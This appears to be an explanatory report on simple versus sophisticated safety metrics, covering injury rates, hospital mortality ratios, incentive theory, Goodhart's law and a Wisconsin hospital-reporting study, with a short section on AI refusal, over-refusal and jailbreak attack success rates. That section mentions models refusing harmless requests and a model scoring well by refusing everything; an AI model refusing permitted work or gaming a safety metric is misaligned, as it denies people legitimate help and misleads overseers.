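# Simple and sophisticated safety metrics as drivers of organizational change

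## What safety metrics are for, and what makes one simple

A safety metric is a number that people use to judge how safe an organization, a workplace or an AI system is. Factories post injury rates, hospitals publish death and infection rates, and AI companies report how often their models decline dangerous requests. Organizations can often choose between a crude number that everyone understands and a more exact one that few people understand and many dispute.

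A safety manager who oversees several plants can post a plain injury rate for each, meaning the number of recorded injuries for a fixed amount of work, or a rate that gives worse injuries more weight. The National Academies' *Safety and Environmental Metrics Employed by Private Companies Surveyed for This Report*, a list based on data from Corning, Dow Chemical, Motorola and Praxair, includes both kinds. In its weighted rate, an injury that needs only medical treatment counts once, one that puts the worker on restricted duties counts three times, one that keeps the worker at home counts nine times, and a death counts twenty-seven times.

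Suppose two plants each log 350,000 working hours and three injuries in a year. At the first plant, all three injured workers need medical treatment and go back to their jobs. At the second, one is treated and goes back to work, one goes on light duties and one stays at home. Both plants have a plain rate of 1.71, but the weighted rate is 1.71 for the first and 7.43 for the second.

The weighted rate is probably closer to what most people mean by safety, but the second plant's manager can now ask why the figure is nine and not five, why three injuries with time off should weigh as much as a death, and whether a less cautious doctor would have sent the worker straight back. Answering such objections takes time. NHS England and NHS Improvement (2022), in *Measurement for improvement*, a guide for staff of the English health service, warn that when measures are unreliable, people can challenge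 any action they oppose and delay it until better data arrive.

### Simple, sophisticated, contested

A simple metric is one that an outsider can understand and recompute, usually a single count, rate or grade. A sophisticated metric adds severity weights, an adjustment for difficult cases or a statistical model to be more accurate. The difference is one of degree. An outsider with the injury log and the four weights could also recompute the 7.43, but could not tell from the log whether nine is the right weight for an injury with time off.

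A metric is contested when the people it measures, or experts, dispute how to compute it or what follows from it. Weights and models give people more to dispute, but people can also dispute a simple count, because someone has to decide what to count.

A metric is directional if it can show whether safety is getting better or worse, but not by exactly how much. Much of the case for simple metrics depends on the claim that managers only need to know the direction.

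Buy-in is the willingness of the people being measured to accept a metric and act on it. According to *A mixed-methods study of challenges experienced by clinical teams in measuring improvement*, buy-in requires that participants find the data credible and that collecting it not burden them too much. These conditions conflict, because the extra detail that makes a number credible to a specialist is usually detail that someone on a ward or shop floor has to record.

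### Four common rates

One workplace metric and three AI metrics recur in the evidence on this subject. Each takes one line of arithmetic.

| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total recordable incident rate (TRIR) | recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked | 3 × 200,000 ÷ 350,000 = 1.71 |
| Refusal rate | prompts declined ÷ prompts given | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% |
| Over-refusal rate | harmless prompts declined ÷ harmless prompts given | 12 ÷ 250 = 4.8% |
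| Attack success rate | successful attempts ÷ all attempts | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% |

TRIR is the plain injury rate from the example of the two plants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* explains that the 200,000 hours represent 100 employees working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so a TRIR of 1.71 means about 1.7 cases a year for every hundred full-time workers. "Recordable" cases are those that US rules require an employer to log, including cases with days away from work, a job transfer or restricted duties. The Bureau gives the example of a fictitious machinery maker with seven cases in 400,000 hours, a rate of 3.5. Firms of similar size in that industry average 6.5, and half of them are at or below 4.9, so the company can see within minutes that it does better than most of its peers. The comparison is less reliable for small firms,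 where one case can change the rate substantially, so OSHA (2016), the US workplace safety regulator, suggests combining three years of cases and hours.

The three AI rates concern language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the prompts that people type into them. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts looks safe. For instance, OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests built around cyberattacks and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

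Refusing a harmless prompt is a fault. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer's question, "How to kill a python process", which contains an alarming verb but only asks how to stop a program. Training a model to reject more truly harmful prompts can make it reject more questions like this one too. Developers therefore tend to report how a model handles both harmful and harmless prompts. Anthropic did so for its Opus 5 model, and OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had improved on its predecessor both in handling unsafe requests and in not refusing harmless ones.

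Even a simple rate like this depends on a definition. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts a harmless prompt as over-refused if the model declines it fully or in part. If the model in the table partly declined eight more of the 250 prompts, its over-refusal rate would rise from 4.8% to 8%.

The attack success rate measures the same behaviour from the attacker's side. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model. They argue that two such rates are comparable only if both estimate the same thing and both estimate it well. Comparisons of attack success rates are often like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. For example, an attack that works one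 time in ten will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. If a table lists 10% for one model and 65% for another, the difference may therefore arise only because the first model was attacked once and the second ten times.

### Accuracy and its limits

Risk adjustment means correcting a result for how hard the cases were. A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths, however good its doctors are. Toulany and Shojania (2025), in *Measurement for Improvement*, report that a critic of England's hospital league tables objected in the mid-nineteenth century to comparing healthy farm labourers with sickly London mechanics. A modern answer is the hospital standardised mortality ratio, which divides actual deaths by the number a statistical model expects for that hospital's patients. With 90 deaths against an expected 100, the ratio is 0.90. If the hospital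 then records its patients' chronic illnesses more thoroughly and the expected figure rises to 120, the ratio falls to 0.75 even though the number of deaths hasn't changed. Rival adjustment models can also give very different results for the same condition, which is a large part of why these ratios are contested.

A confidence interval is a range of true values that fit the data, allowing for chance. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. Toulany and Shojania describe an audit in which six of 12 patients received the recommended care, against a standard of 80%. The interval runs from roughly 21% to 79%, which is too wide to show whether the clinic treats a quarter of its patients correctly or three quarters. But because the interval excludes 80%, a clinic that only needs to know whether it has a problem can stop the audit there.

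Construct validity is whether a score measures what it is said to measure. A metric can be exact and still lack it. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable AI behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Anybody could apply that rule without error, but it would have nothing to do with safety. Real failures are harder to spot. One American indicator flags hip-fracture surgery in patients whose main diagnosis was something else, on the assumption that they fell in hospital. According to Toulany and Shojania, this works for surgical patients, but many of the medical patients it flags broke the hip before they arrived. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing language models) and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or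 statistical tests to compare results.

A test is saturated when nearly everyone scores near the top, so that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the first and fifth model on each of 60 benchmarks with the uncertainty in their scores, and rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. A cluster of models near the top may mean that they have mastered the task, if the test was valid, but it can hide differences that still matter if the test was too small or too narrow.

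### Improvement, accountability, research

How accurate a metric needs to be depends on what people want it for. *The Three Faces of Performance Measurement* (Solberg, Mosser and McDonald, 1997) distinguishes three uses, drawing on work with clinicians in Minnesota.

A team that measures to improve its own way of working needs data to identify the problem that deserves attention, a baseline, and another measurement after the change. A metric that shows only whether things are getting better or worse is often enough, as long as the team gets it quickly and keeps its definition fixed. For example, a plant that misses a fifth of its injuries every month can still detect a fall, because it misses the same share before and after the change.

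Measurement for accountability serves outsiders, who choose results that matter to them, such as complication rates or costs. Those results usually reveal little about how they were achieved or what to change. They also require more precision, because errors that cancel out within one plant don't cancel out between two plants that record injuries differently. Deber and Schwartz (2016) reviewed public health organizations in *What's Measured Is Not Necessarily What Matters* and similarly concluded that comparing units takes rigorous definition and measurement, while improvement may need more flexibility. Risk adjustment is hardest to do without when measurement is used for accountability.

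Researchers want to know whether something works in general, so they have to rule out chance and rival explanations. Solberg and colleagues considered this kind of measurement too slow, expensive and elaborate for improving a single clinic. They added that it appeals to physicians anyway, because physicians are scientists and know it well, and that this gets in the way of improvement work.

People do not always use a metric as its designers intended. The NHS Safety Thermometer was a deliberately plain monthly count of four harms (pressure ulcers, falls, blood clots, and urinary infections in patients with catheters) covering about 200,000 patients across England. Its designers wanted it to take ten minutes per patient and meant it only for local improvement, not for blame. Armstrong, Brewster and colleagues (2018), in *Taking the heat or taking the temperature?*, observed 19 care organizations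 and conducted 126 interviews, and found that staff tended to see it as another way to allocate blame. The health service published the figures and paid organizations to collect them, which led staff to doubt that the count was only for local improvement. Interviews and observation can show how people understood the count and why, but not how much their suspicion changed patient care.

### Three positions

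One school of thought favors starting with a simple number and refining it later, if at all. NHS England and NHS Improvement tell staff to seek "usefulness and not perfection" and to measure just enough to reach the next step. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, warns of teams that want all the available data before they change anything, when a basic sense of whether a change is helping would be enough to continue. On this view, the audit of 12 patients is a success because it cost very little and showed that the clinic had to do something.

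Others would make sure a metric is sound before using it to guide decisions. A metric with poor construct validity can send effort in the wrong direction, and Bean and colleagues list misdirected research and badly grounded policy among the consequences. They also note that AI safety benchmarks often aim at concepts without an agreed definition, such as "harmlessness", so an organization that starts quickly may work on the wrong thing. Lost credibility is also hard to win back. *A mixed-methods study of challenges experienced by clinical teams in measuring improvement* found that poor measurement makes clinicians less likely to take the results of later projects seriously.

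The remaining position is that organizations should not steer safety by numbers. Don Berwick, whom Armstrong and colleagues quote, wrote that hardly any measure of people's performance can "survive the fear of those who are measured". The columnist Simon Caulkin, cited in a World Bank publication, warned that organizations manage what they measure even when doing so harms their purpose. Numbers also miss problems. In one patient-safety study that Toulany and Shojania describe, problems of clinical judgement made up 25% of malpractice claims but 1% of incident reports, while executives who walked the wards reported broken sinks and faulty information systems. People who hold this position would rely more on inspection, conversation and professional judgement. Few hold it without qualification. The statistician Edwards Deming called the idea that one cannot manage what one cannot measure "a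 costly myth", but he still thought measurement fundamental to improvement.

### What decides between them

The disagreement is mostly about what happens after an organization adopts a metric, and four things go a long way towards settling it.

The most basic test of a safety metric is whether anyone acts on it. A rough injury rate that leads managers to repair a machine guard does more good than an accurate severity-weighted index that they reject or never read.

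A metric should also show correctly whether safety is improving or getting worse. A manager can work with a rough number if it does. But an injury rate also falls when workers stop reporting injuries, and a model that refuses every prompt has a perfect refusal rate even though it is useless.

A metric may also work differently once money, rank or reputation depends on it. Armstrong and colleagues list gaming, where people manipulate the data to look good, and effort substitution, where they neglect what is not measured. Sophistication does not always prevent such distortions. The mortality ratio, for example, improves with better record-keeping.

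Finally, an organization may struggle to replace a metric when a better one comes along, because contracts, rules, records and habits come to depend on it. A new metric also breaks the comparison with earlier years and upsets whoever scored well on the old one. This persistence is called lock-in. People who say "start simple and refine later" assume that the organization can replace its first metric. Where lock-in is strong, the choice of that metric deserves much more care than its simplicity suggests.

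## Theory: when a cruder measure should do better

A crude metric can do more good than an exact one if enough extra people act on it to make up for its errors. Theory can show which assumptions this conclusion depends on and how quickly it fails when they change, but not how often they hold in real factories, hospitals or AI companies.

### Models that managers will use

The operations researcher John Little opened *Models and Managers* (1970) by complaining that managers "practically never use" the models management scientists build for them. Many models left out what managers could control, and good data were hard to get. Managers also rejected models they did not understand and went back to very simple reasoning, often about one variable at a time.

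Little proposed a "decision calculus", a set of procedures that combines data with the manager's own judgement. It should be simple (easy to understand), robust (hard to get absurd answers from), and easy to control, so that the manager knows which inputs would produce a given output. Little also wanted it to adapt to new information, be easy to communicate with, and cover the important issues as completely as possible.

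Completeness and simplicity are in tension. Little dealt with this by leaving out unimportant matters and filling gaps in the data with managers' own estimates. By these standards, a plain injury rate is simple but does badly on much else. It is incomplete because it ignores severity, and it isn't robust because underreporting improves it.

The evidence for the decision calculus is mixed. Little (2004), in *Comments on "Models and Managers"*, cites two field experiments and a laboratory study in which people made better decisions with a model that included their own estimates. In two other sets of laboratory experiments, people with such a model did worse on average. These studies all compared having a model with having none, so they don't test whether managers prefer simple models to complex ones.

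Little mostly relies on practitioners' experience to answer that question. Marshall Fisher, who built models for logistics and retailing, told him that most of his failures came from giving managers sophisticated black boxes, because they would not carry out recommendations they didn't understand. But Fisher also built complex models that planned delivery routes overnight without anyone's approval, and those worked well once he had validated them. If he is right, simplicity matters most when someone has to agree before anything happens, as a plant manager does with a safety target.

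### Numbers for people who distrust experts

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that experts who could otherwise rely on their own judgement adopt fixed rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them, because a rule leaves less room for favouritism. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which made its cost-benefit analysis of dams and other waterworks more uniform as rival agencies and other opponents attacked its figures.

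According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024), Britain's nineteenth-century actuaries, by contrast, insisted that a sound life-insurance company depends on "judgment and discretion", and they worried that uniform rules from the state would produce "uniform errors". The worry was reasonable, because a bad uniform rule leads every company into the same mistake, but the actuaries also had an interest in keeping outsiders from checking their work.

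In *The Greatest Number*, a Triple Canopy interview, Porter says rule-bound rigor "enforces a kind of equality" because nobody gets special treatment. His interviewer raises a drawback that Porter's book also describes. Early twentieth-century philanthropists and social workers used statistics to learn about people they did not know and often did not care to know.

Porter's argument supports metrics that follow a fixed rule, but these aren't always simple. A hospital's standardized mortality ratio follows a rule, but a patients' group that distrusts the hospital has to trust whoever built the statistical model. The group can check a plain count of deaths itself if it can see the records. Porter's history explains why institutions under attack adopted such rules, but doesn't show that their decisions improved.

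### The angle between measure and goal

Neither Little nor Porter says how much accuracy is worth giving up for wider use. The economist George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) has a model of performance pay that helps quantify this tradeoff. The version below leaves out random noise.

1. A manager decides how much effort to put into each of several activities. The list of efforts is a = (a₁, a₂, …).
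2. The organization gains f·a, which stands for f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …. Each f is the value of one unit of effort on that activity.
3. The metric improves by g·a. Each g is the improvement in the metric from one unit of effort.
4. Effort costs the manager |a|²/2, or (a₁² + a₂² + …)/2, so each extra unit on the same activity costs more than the last.
5. The organization pays a fixed salary plus a reward b for each unit of the metric.

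The manager picks the efforts that maximise b(g·a) − |a|²/2. Doing more of activity 1 adds to the reward at a rate of bg₁ and to the burden of effort at a rate of a₁, so the manager stops where a₁ = bg₁. The same holds for every other activity, which gives a = bg. The goal f does not appear in this result, so the manager works on whatever moves the metric.

The net gain to both sides is the value produced minus the cost of the effort, or f·a − |a|²/2. Putting in a = bg turns this into b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. If f and g both have length 1, f·g is the cosine of the angle θ between them, and the net gain is

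b cosθ − b²/2.

This is largest when b = cosθ, where it equals cos²θ/2. A perfect metric has cosθ = 1 and yields 1/2, so a metric with cosθ = 0.7 yields 49% as much.

Suppose a plant manager can repair machine guards or supervise contractors, with values f = (0.8, 0.6), and the metric counts only guard repairs, so g = (1, 0). Then cosθ and the best reward are both 0.8. The manager puts 0.8 units of effort into guards and none into contractors, which produces a value of 0.64 at a cost of 0.32. The net gain is 0.32, compared with 0.5 under a perfect metric.

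An organization that treats the measure as if it were the goal, a habit called surrogation, sets b = 1. The net gain is then cosθ − 1/2. When θ is more than 60 degrees, cosθ is below 0.5 and the net gain is negative, which means people work hard but the benefit is smaller than the burden of the work.

### When wider uptake makes up for a worse angle

Baker's model assumes that everyone responds to the metric. To illustrate partial adoption, this report adds a step that is not in the model, multiplying the net gain by the share of units that adopt the metric. The numbers here are also made up for illustration. Suppose 80% of units adopt a crude metric with cosθ = 0.7, but only 30% adopt a fine one with cosθ = 0.95.

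| Metric | Gain at the best reward | Gain at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0.80 × 0.245 = 0.196 | 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.160 |
| Fine | 0.30 × 0.451 = 0.135 | 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 |

The crude metric does better in both columns. At the best reward, it does better whenever the ratio of the two uptakes exceeds the squared ratio of the two cosines. In the example, the uptake ratio is 2.67, above the threshold of (0.95/0.7)², or about 1.84.

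The crude metric's lead is not very secure. If training or better explanation raised the fine metric's uptake from 30% to 44%, it would win at the best reward, and at b = 1 an uptake of 36% would be enough. The crude metric also loses at b = 1 if its cosθ falls from 0.70 to 0.66. If its cosθ fell to 0.45, its gain at b = 1 would be negative, and wide uptake would increase the harm because 80% of units would be following it.

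Noise can also make a cruder metric do better. Metrics move partly by chance, and people who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it. If this extra pay costs kb²/2, where k rises with the noise and with the dislike of risk, the best net gain falls to cos²θ/(2(1 + k)). An injury rate that counts a death twenty-seven times may follow the real harm more closely than a plain rate, but one accident can make it jump. If k is 1 for the fine metric and close to 0 for the crude one, the fine metric yields a net gain of 0.226 and the crude one 0.245, even if everybody adopts both.

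Two of the example's assumptions matter a lot. It assigns a gain of zero to units that ignore the metric, although they may be doing good safety work anyway. It also assumes the organization knows cosθ, which is needed to set the best reward, but an organization that chose a crude metric for lack of anything better is unlikely to know it. The column for b = 1 may therefore be closer to practice, and the crude metric's lead is smaller there.

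### Work that nobody measures

In Baker's model, effort on guards doesn't make it harder to supervise contractors. In a real plant, the two tasks compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, include that competition in their model. They also assume that people enjoy their work up to a point, so workers still put in some effort on a fixed wage.

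Their example is a building contractor working on someone's home. The client can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and helpful, and without that care the job is worth nothing. On a fixed wage, the contractor willingly works a certain number of hours and divides them as the client asks, so both get done. Any bonus for punctuality moves all the hours to punctuality and makes the job worthless. A penalty for punctuality leaves the client with fewer hours and a late job. The client therefore does best with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

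This result is extreme because the assumptions are extreme: the unmeasured work is essential, and an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. In less extreme cases, and without noise, the best reward for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction is the effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each unit that the measured task gains. If both values are 1 and half a unit leaves, the best reward is 0.5, and if a whole unit leaves, it is zero. If the two tasks help each other, the fraction is negative and the reward should be above 1.

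Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They add that factory workers paid by output may neglect or abuse the machines. They cite fast-food chains as evidence: franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. This pattern fits the model, but it could have other explanations.

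For safety metrics, the model implies that a simple count can be harmless when posted on a noticeboard but harmful when bonuses depend on it. A more sophisticated count helps only if it measures the neglected work. Weighting injuries by severity, for example, still leaves out hazards that haven't hurt anyone yet. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own remedies, which don't change the metric, are to monitor quality wherever pay depends on quantity or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

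### Coarse grades and reluctant participants

A crude result can also attract people who would avoid an exact one. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, argue that many certifiers measure quality precisely but publish only a pass because a firm of middling quality won't pay for a certificate that shows it is middling.

In their simplest case, quality lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Each firm knows its own quality and can apply for certification at a cost of c. The public assumes that an uncertified firm has the average quality of all uncertified firms. Under exact grading, the firm that is just willing to apply has quality x, where x − c = x/2, so x = 2c. If c is 0.4, only firms above 0.8 apply. The public's average squared error about quality is 2c³/3, or 0.043.

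Now suppose the certifier only announces which firms are above 0.5. The public values a firm that passes at 0.75 and an uncertified one at 0.25. Passing gains a firm 0.5 and applying costs 0.4, so every firm in the upper half applies. The error falls to 1/48, or 0.021, although each certificate contains less information. Exact grading is better when applying is cheap, with an error of 0.0007 at c = 0.1. The two schemes have equal error at a cost of about 0.315.

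An "honors" scheme, which gives middling firms a plain pass and publishes exact results for the best, can do better than either pass-fail or exact grading. At c = 0.4 it reduces the error to 0.011. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that in their setting the best scheme is always either pass-fail or honors, never exact grading for everyone.

The argument applies only if firms can decline to be graded. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that, among labels for environmental and social quality in OECD countries, only five of 174 voluntary ones gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory ones did. This fits their theory, although five mandatory labels is a small sample. Because the argument depends on participation being voluntary, it does little to justify crude injury rates where the law requires employers to keep the injury log. It is more relevant to an AI developer deciding whether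 to let an outside group test its model.

The model also takes quality as fixed, so it can't show that coarse grades make anyone safer. Coarse grades also don't imply that the certifier is trying to serve the public. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor's *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?* models credit-rating agencies that issue coarse ratings to maximise their own revenue, though the result may still be good for society.

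### Simple rules when data are scarce

Sometimes the cruder measure is also more accurate. The weights in a sophisticated metric often come from past cases. If there are few cases, the weights reflect chance patterns that don't recur, a problem called over-fitting.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared fitted weights with equal ones. Equal weighting means putting every predictor on a common scale and adding them up. For 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois with 10 predictors each, equal weights correlated 0.60 with later grades. Fitted weights reached 0.57 on students not used to fit them, and human judges averaged 0.33. Fitted weights did better with far more data. For 861 psychiatric patients with 11 test scores each, they correlated 0.46 with the later diagnosis, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Dawes put the threshold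 for fitted weights to do better at about 15 or 20 cases per predictor.

Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. Take the weights of one, three and nine for the three kinds of non-fatal injury in the National Academies' list, and suppose that plants' rates for each kind are uncorrelated and on a common scale. Replacing the nine with a five gives an index that correlates 0.97 with the original, so the choice between them makes little difference. Giving all three kinds the same weight lowers the correlation to 0.79. In real injury logs, minor cases far outnumber serious ones, so a plain count mostly tracks the minor ones unless someone rescales it.

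Dawes's method still needs experts to choose the predictors and to know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. A predictor with the wrong sign makes the predictions worse, and the method's simplicity doesn't correct for that. His most quoted example predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more. Harford (2026) cautions in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that counting first may influence how people then judge their relationship, and one woman decided to file for divorce after doing the count.

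Equal weights can also settle a dispute. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, but policymakers could not agree how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate bullets on these three criteria, then weighted the criteria equally. The highest-scoring bullet stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council and all the other parties accepted it. Dawes notes that any weighting would have picked one of eight bullets, so equal weights probably helped more with agreement than with accuracy.

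*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, argues for simple rules in finance. It cites a study of investors in which splitting money equally between assets beat mathematically optimised portfolios unless the optimiser had more than 3,000 months of data, or about 250 years. Its main target is the Basel international bank rules. The 1988 version had 30 pages and five risk weights, so anyone could work out a bank's capital ratio on paper. The 2004 version had 347 pages and encouraged banks to use their own risk models.

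In banking, the cruder measure is the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) by its total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but counts safer assets for less. Suppose a bank has 5 in capital, 50 in government bonds with a weight of zero and 50 in loans with a weight of 50%. Its leverage ratio is 5% and its risk-weighted ratio is 5/25, or 20%. If the bank's own model cuts the weight on loans to 40%, its risk-weighted ratio rises to 25%, although its capital and assets haven't changed.

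Research on the financial crisis of 2007–2010 partly supports the simpler ratio. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman and colleagues, 2021) found that simple indicators such as leverage often predicted the failure of large banks better than more complex ones. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang) examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that leverage was the better predictor for large banks, while both leverage and the risk-weighted ratio mattered for smaller ones. But *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2012) found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted better in some circumstances.

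These studies compare the two ratios across many banks, but mostly within one crisis. They also don't settle why risk weights did poorly among large banks. There may have been too little data to set the weights well, or banks may have chosen weights that made them look safer. More data would help only with the first problem. *Bank Leverage Ratios, Risk and Competition* explains that regulators added a leverage ratio alongside the risk-weighted one in the next version of the rules because banks with low leverage ratios had often got into severe trouble despite high risk-weighted ratios.

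### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The calculations above treat Baker's angle θ as fixed, but it can grow once people have a reason to move the metric. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. Around the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. Both claims are called laws, but neither includes a threshold for how much pressure is too much.

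Baker's model helps explain why a metric with a good record can fail. His example is a school system that tests its pupils but doesn't use the scores to motivate teachers. The scores may be a good guide to learning until the school system starts paying teachers for them, which gives teachers a reason to teach to the test. The old correlation between scores and learning came from a time when nobody was trying to raise the scores for their own sake, so it is little help in predicting what teachers will do once their pay depends on them.

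Rewarding a manager for a lower injury rate can have the same effect. Suppose only repairs have any value, so f = (1, 0), but discouraging workers from reporting injuries improves the rate more than repairs do, so g = (0.4, 0.92). Then cosθ is 0.4. At b = 1 the manager spends most of the effort on discouraging reports, for a net loss of 0.1. At b = 0.2 there is still a gain of 0.06. In general, the reward causes a net loss once b exceeds 2cosθ, which is 0.8 here. The objections are therefore strongest where the stakes are high and the metric is only loosely tied to the goal.

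They also depend on how easily people can move the metric without serving the goal. Keeping a sprained wrist out of the log is much easier than hiding a death. Publishing an AI model's over-refusal rate next to its refusal rate removes the reward for refusing everything, and audits make shortcuts riskier. People also need time to find shortcuts, so a metric that worked in its first year may not work in its fifth. This is especially worrying where lock-in makes the metric hard to drop.

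It isn't obvious whether a sophisticated metric resists gaming better than a simple one. A simple metric shows people which activities are rewarded. People who don't know which tasks will count can't concentrate on the easy ones, but they also carry more risk and may well trust the scheme less. Haldane and Madouros argue that complexity makes the problem worse, because complex rules lead people to focus on the small print. Their example is doctors who fear litigation and so send too many patients to hospital, where the patients may catch infections.

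Who controls a metric's inputs probably matters more than how many terms its formula has. A bank that sets its own risk weights can improve its capital ratio without becoming safer, and a hospital can improve its mortality ratio through record-keeping. The hospital can't change a plain count of deaths that way, although it can still lower the count by turning away the sickest patients.

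## Experiments on how people accept and use measures

The calculation in favor of a crude metric assumed that far more units would adopt it than would adopt a finer one. Experiments can show what makes people adopt a measure. The experimenter gives groups different measures, or different reasons to care about the same measure, and compares what people do. If the experimenter assigns people to groups at random, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference too large to be chance must come from what the experimenter changed.

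Most of these experiments are short and use students or online workers, who can gain or lose a few dollars. They show how people think about a measure, but they are a poor guide to what a hospital or factory will do with it over several years. A study in Wisconsin followed hospitals for two years, with less control than a laboratory experiment.

### A public report on Wisconsin hospitals

In the fall of 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison that buys health care together, published a report called QualityCounts on 24 hospitals in south central Wisconsin. Each hospital got a mark for surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee surgery, cardiac care and maternity care. A plus meant fewer mistakes, complications and deaths than expected, a circle meant an average number, and a minus meant more than expected. The report listed the best hospitals first and marked the top group with a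 colored band. It went out with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used the public QualityCounts report in an experiment. They randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. Seven hospitals were dropped for inadequate data, leaving 115, including those in the public report. About nine months after publication, the researchers asked chief executives, medical directors and heads of quality improvement what they thought of QualityCounts and what their hospitals were doing to improve care. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) then compared the hospitals' results over the two years after publication.

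| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the report's data, as staff rated it (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.6 | in between |
| Improvement activities in obstetrics (out of 7) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care (out of 4) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics working to reduce hemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in obstetrics still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | about two thirds of 15 | almost as large a share of 12 |

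Buy-in includes both accepting a metric and acting on it, and in Wisconsin the two did not go together. Staff at the publicly rated hospitals thought least of the report, but their hospitals did the most in response. Within the public group, staff at hospitals with worse obstetric marks had less faith in the data (a correlation of 0.35). In the other two groups, the marks made no difference to what staff thought. This looks like defensiveness, although staff at a hospital with an undeserved poor mark would also have good reason to object.

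The extra work was in the areas that the report covered. When Hibbard and colleagues asked where hospitals had put most of their effort in the past year, all three groups gave similar answers, most often pain control, restraints and fall prevention. If the publicly rated hospitals had simply been more eager to improve, their answers would probably have differed too.

The work also seems to have helped. Among the publicly rated hospitals, the nine whose obstetric rating improved had reported an average of 5.7 activities to reduce complications, compared with 2.6 at the ten whose rating stayed the same. The only hospital whose rating fell had reported four.

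### How much the Wisconsin study can support

The hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random. They were included because they were in the Alliance's area, and the Alliance may already have made them more alert to quality. There were no statistically significant differences between them and the other hospitals in size or earlier performance. But only 5% of them had started with a better-than-expected mark in maternity care, compared with 21% of the private-report group and 26% of the group without a report, so they had more room to improve. The comparison of low scorers avoids this problem because all of those hospitals started with a minus.

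However, that comparison depends on very few hospitals. If two thirds of 15 means ten, chance would produce a gap this large between the public and private groups about three times in 100. If one more of the eight hospitals in the public group had kept its minus, that would rise to nine times in 100, above the usual cutoff of five. More than a third of the low scorers that received no report also lost their minus within two years, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

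The survey has its own weaknesses. The researchers didn't ask about improvement activities before publication, because they worried that asking would prompt hospitals to start some, so some of the 3.4 activities may be older than the report. The hospitals also reported on themselves. Response rates differed too, with 75% of the people approached in the public group replying, compared with 52% in the group without a report.

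In a second analysis, which gave more weight to larger hospitals and more precise scores, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount, and both improved more than the group without a report. The difference from the first analysis came mainly from one large regional hospital in the public report, which fell from average to worse than expected. Without it, the average improvement was 0.69 in the public group, 0.37 in the private group and 0.10 in the group without a report. Hibbard and colleagues treat this hospital as an exception. But it treats many patients, and leaving out an inconvenient case after seeing the results is risky.

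The evidence that publicity led hospitals to do more is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved patient safety more than private feedback would have. Two other events probably made the groups more alike. Hospitals in the private and no-report groups received a copy of QualityCounts with their survey invitation, and a coalition of maternity-care providers later campaigned against hemorrhage at hospitals across the state.

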